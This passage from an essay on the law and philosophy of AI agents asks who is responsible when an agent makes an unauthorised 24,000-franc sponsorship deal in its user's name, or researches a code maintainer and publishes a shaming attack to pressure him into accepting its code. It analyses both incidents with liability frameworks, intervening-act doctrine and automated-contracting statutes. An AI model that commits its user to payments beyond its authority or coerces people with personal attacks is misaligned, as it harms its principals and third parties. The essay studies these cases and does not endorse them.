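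This leads to the view that, in some cases, nobody performed the act that seems to have taken place. A businessman in Switzerland received the words of an agreement, but perhaps neither Heyneman nor the agent agreed to pay. Similarly, a hostile article about Shambaugh appeared, but if the operator did not aim at him and the agent could not aim at anyone, perhaps nobody attacked him.

It is easier to accept this for Davos than for the attack. A ticket can be misprinted with a price of £1 when nobody meant to offer a seat at that price, and the company then has to decide whether to honour it. But the agent that wrote about Shambaugh searched for material, selected what would hurt him and tried to shame him into accepting its code. For the attack, unlike a misprint, we can construct the kind of series that Anscombe used to identify a person's reasons: the agent searched his record to accuse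 him of hypocrisy, accused him to put pressure on him, and put pressure on him to get the code accepted.

Anyone who denies that the agent attacked Shambaugh therefore has to say that this series only looks like a series of reasons. Those who think the agent did attack him can accept that it is the author of the attack, but must then decide whether that affects how people should treat it. Neither view makes the operator the attacker. Even if the attack has no author, someone may still have to pay for the harm, as the case of the dog's owner shows.

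### Looking for the step that left the plan

Yao offers courts a way to allocate liability without deciding what an AI system intends. The framework draws on the American philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity. In Bratman's account, when two people act together, each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, they respond to each other and stay committed, and all this is common knowledge between them. Yao uses these conditions as a checklist for finding where an arrangement that looked like cooperation broke down, but does not think that people share activities with AI systems in Bratman's full sense.

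Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction:

- In pure tool use, the user controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary rules about defective products apply.
- In collaborative planning, one side sets the goal or gives the advice and the other works out how to act on it. If the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, drawing on the control test. If the agent advises and a professional acts on its advice, as when lawyers filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, the rules about professional negligence and misleading information apply.
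- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the user's goal with another. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a legal term for leaving one's duties to pursue something of one's own. The user is no longer liable, and the developer is liable for a defective design.

A court would apply these categories to the step that caused harm, not to the whole incident. It would examine the log of the user's messages and the agent's actions to answer four questions. Did a human set a goal? Does a chain of smaller goals connect it to the harmful step? Did the agent have permission for that step? If the step was risky, for example because it was irreversible or affected other people, did the user confirm it first? A step that is connected to the goal but unauthorised counts as collaborative planning, while a step with no connection to the goal counts as drift.

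Under the framework, the Davos sponsorship was an unauthorised means to a goal that Heyneman had set. Yao would hold the developer responsible if the agent could make financial commitments without spending limits or confirmation. Heyneman might share the fault if he had knowingly let it make unrestricted payments. Yao's proposed general standard for developers would require agents to ask before taking risky steps, show how certain they are, check that they are still pursuing the user's goals and keep reliable logs.

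The advice about confirmation is sensible, but the comparison with independent contractors fits the Davos case poorly because the control test concerns injuries, not contracts. An estate agent is usually an independent contractor, but she can still bind the landlord within her authority. A court deciding whether Heyneman owed 24,000 francs would have to ask what authority he had given the agent and what the businessman could reasonably believe about that authority.

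The attack on Shambaugh raises a problem for the line between unauthorised means and drift. Yao thinks the interaction was collaborative when the operator gave the agent its task, and moved towards drift when the agent responded to the rejection with a personal attack. But the operator wanted the agent's fixes accepted, and shaming the maintainer was a way to try to achieve that. By Yao's own rule, the attack looks like a connected means rather than a new goal. A court's classification of the attack would depend on how broadly the court described the operator's goal, just as the truth of "the director built a hospital" depends on what she asked for.

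The court would also need the agent's log. Shambaugh points out that the only public record is of the agent's activity on the site where programmers share code. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a developer who failed to keep records, but here an anonymous operator controlled the machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

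Yao's question about where the agent departed from the plan is still useful outside court. We can use it to separate Heyneman's approach to the businessman from the payment that followed, and so work out which descriptions of the night's events are true of Heyneman. But we can answer it because we already know what he asked for, and the answer doesn't establish who performed the step he hadn't asked for.

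### Can an AI's choice be a voluntary intervening act?

Hart and Honoré's doctrine might seem to help the users in the last two cases. Heyneman could say that the first agent freely chose to buy a sponsorship, and the operator could say that the second freely chose to attack Shambaugh. Neither result would then trace back to the person who started the agent.

The doctrine requires an act to be free, deliberate and informed. MJ Rathbun's attack was not fully informed, since Shambaugh found obvious factual errors in its posts. It is much harder to say whether the attack was free or deliberate. Nobody threatened the agent, and it compared sources and planned a long article before publishing. But it also acted on an instruction in its personality file not to stand down, and a supporter of the tool view will say it had no more choice than a thermostat. The tests that Hart and Honoré used for people,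 such as whether someone acted in panic or had reached the age of reason, give no clear result for software.

The reasons for the doctrine are easier to apply. Lord Bingham and Glanville Williams both had in mind an adult who can answer for the choice. At present no court can fine an AI agent or send it to prison, so treating its choice as a barrier to the user's responsibility would remove that responsibility without transferring it to the agent. Simester's fairness argument supports giving the user some protection from responsibility for an agent's unexpected conduct, but the user put the agent to work, whereas the attacker in Simester's example had no dealings with the rival gang member.

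On this reasoning, an AI agent is closer to the five-year-old boy who gave Catherine Michael's baby the poison. Michael was still convicted of murder. If a user deliberately tells an agent to publish a lie about a neighbour and it does, the agent's choice would not be a voluntary intervening act. The user would have a weaker excuse than someone who had hired a willing human writer.

Michael wanted her baby dead, whereas the operator may have wanted only bug fixes, so the comparison does not settle Shambaugh's case. Lord Hoffmann's question about the unlocked diesel tap, whether the stranger's act was extraordinary, is more helpful. An operator who tells an agent not to back down and then stops reading its output can expect quarrels, even if this particular article was a surprise. Shambaugh thinks the attack may have been a predictable result of the agent's configuration. As agents do such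 things more often, operators will find it harder to call them extraordinary.

### The autonomy defence and automated contracts

California's legislature has ruled out one form of the argument. Under AB 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault.

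If Californian law applied to the attack on Shambaugh, the operator could not defend against a claim just by saying that the agent had acted alone. Shambaugh would still have to show that the operator had wronged him. The law covers both developers and users, so it does not settle which of them should pay. It rules out the agent's autonomy as a defence, and a legislature can do that without deciding whether the operator attacked anyone.

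AB 316 also causes some difficulty for Yao's account of drift. Yao holds that the user's liability ends when the agent abandons the user's goals, but a user who relied on this in California would seem to be arguing that the system acted autonomously. Yao reads the law as excluding autonomy only as a standalone defence. The user could then argue that he had been careful and could not have foreseen the harm, but his defence would have to depend on those facts rather than on the agent's departure from the plan.

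Contract law dealt with automated systems much earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. Its drafters had in mind programs that followed fixed instructions, but they noted that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left it to courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. A federal statute from 2000 also protects contracts that electronic agents make, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, but this condition leaves open when an action is attributable.

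In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take such actions. However, the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

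Under these rules, the charger purchase is the user's and she has to pay for it, because she sent the Assistant to buy something. In the Davos case, Heyneman may not have used the agent to buy sponsorships at all. If he did, then under the model law's rule he would owe the money even for a deal he could not have expected, unless the businessman had reason to suspect that he could not have expected it. If the agent had written in Heyneman's name at three in the morning and accepted the first price offered, a careful businessman might have been suspicious. If the messages looked like an ordinary negotiation, the contract would probably stand.

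Such a rule could make Heyneman a party to a contract in order to protect the businessman, just as some legal systems hold Ann to a sale that Ben made after she had withdrawn his power. Heyneman would then owe 24,000 francs, but it would not follow that he had decided to sponsor anything.

Many other laws depend on what someone knew or intended, and attributing an agent's action to a person does not mean that the person had that knowledge or intention. Shumaker, an American law firm, notes that courts applying such laws may have to decide whose conduct and intent to attribute to an agent's actions. If an agent tells a seller something false to get a discount, without the user's knowledge, a rule can still make the purchase hers, but she has not lied, just as Ann did not lie when Ben lied about the mileage.
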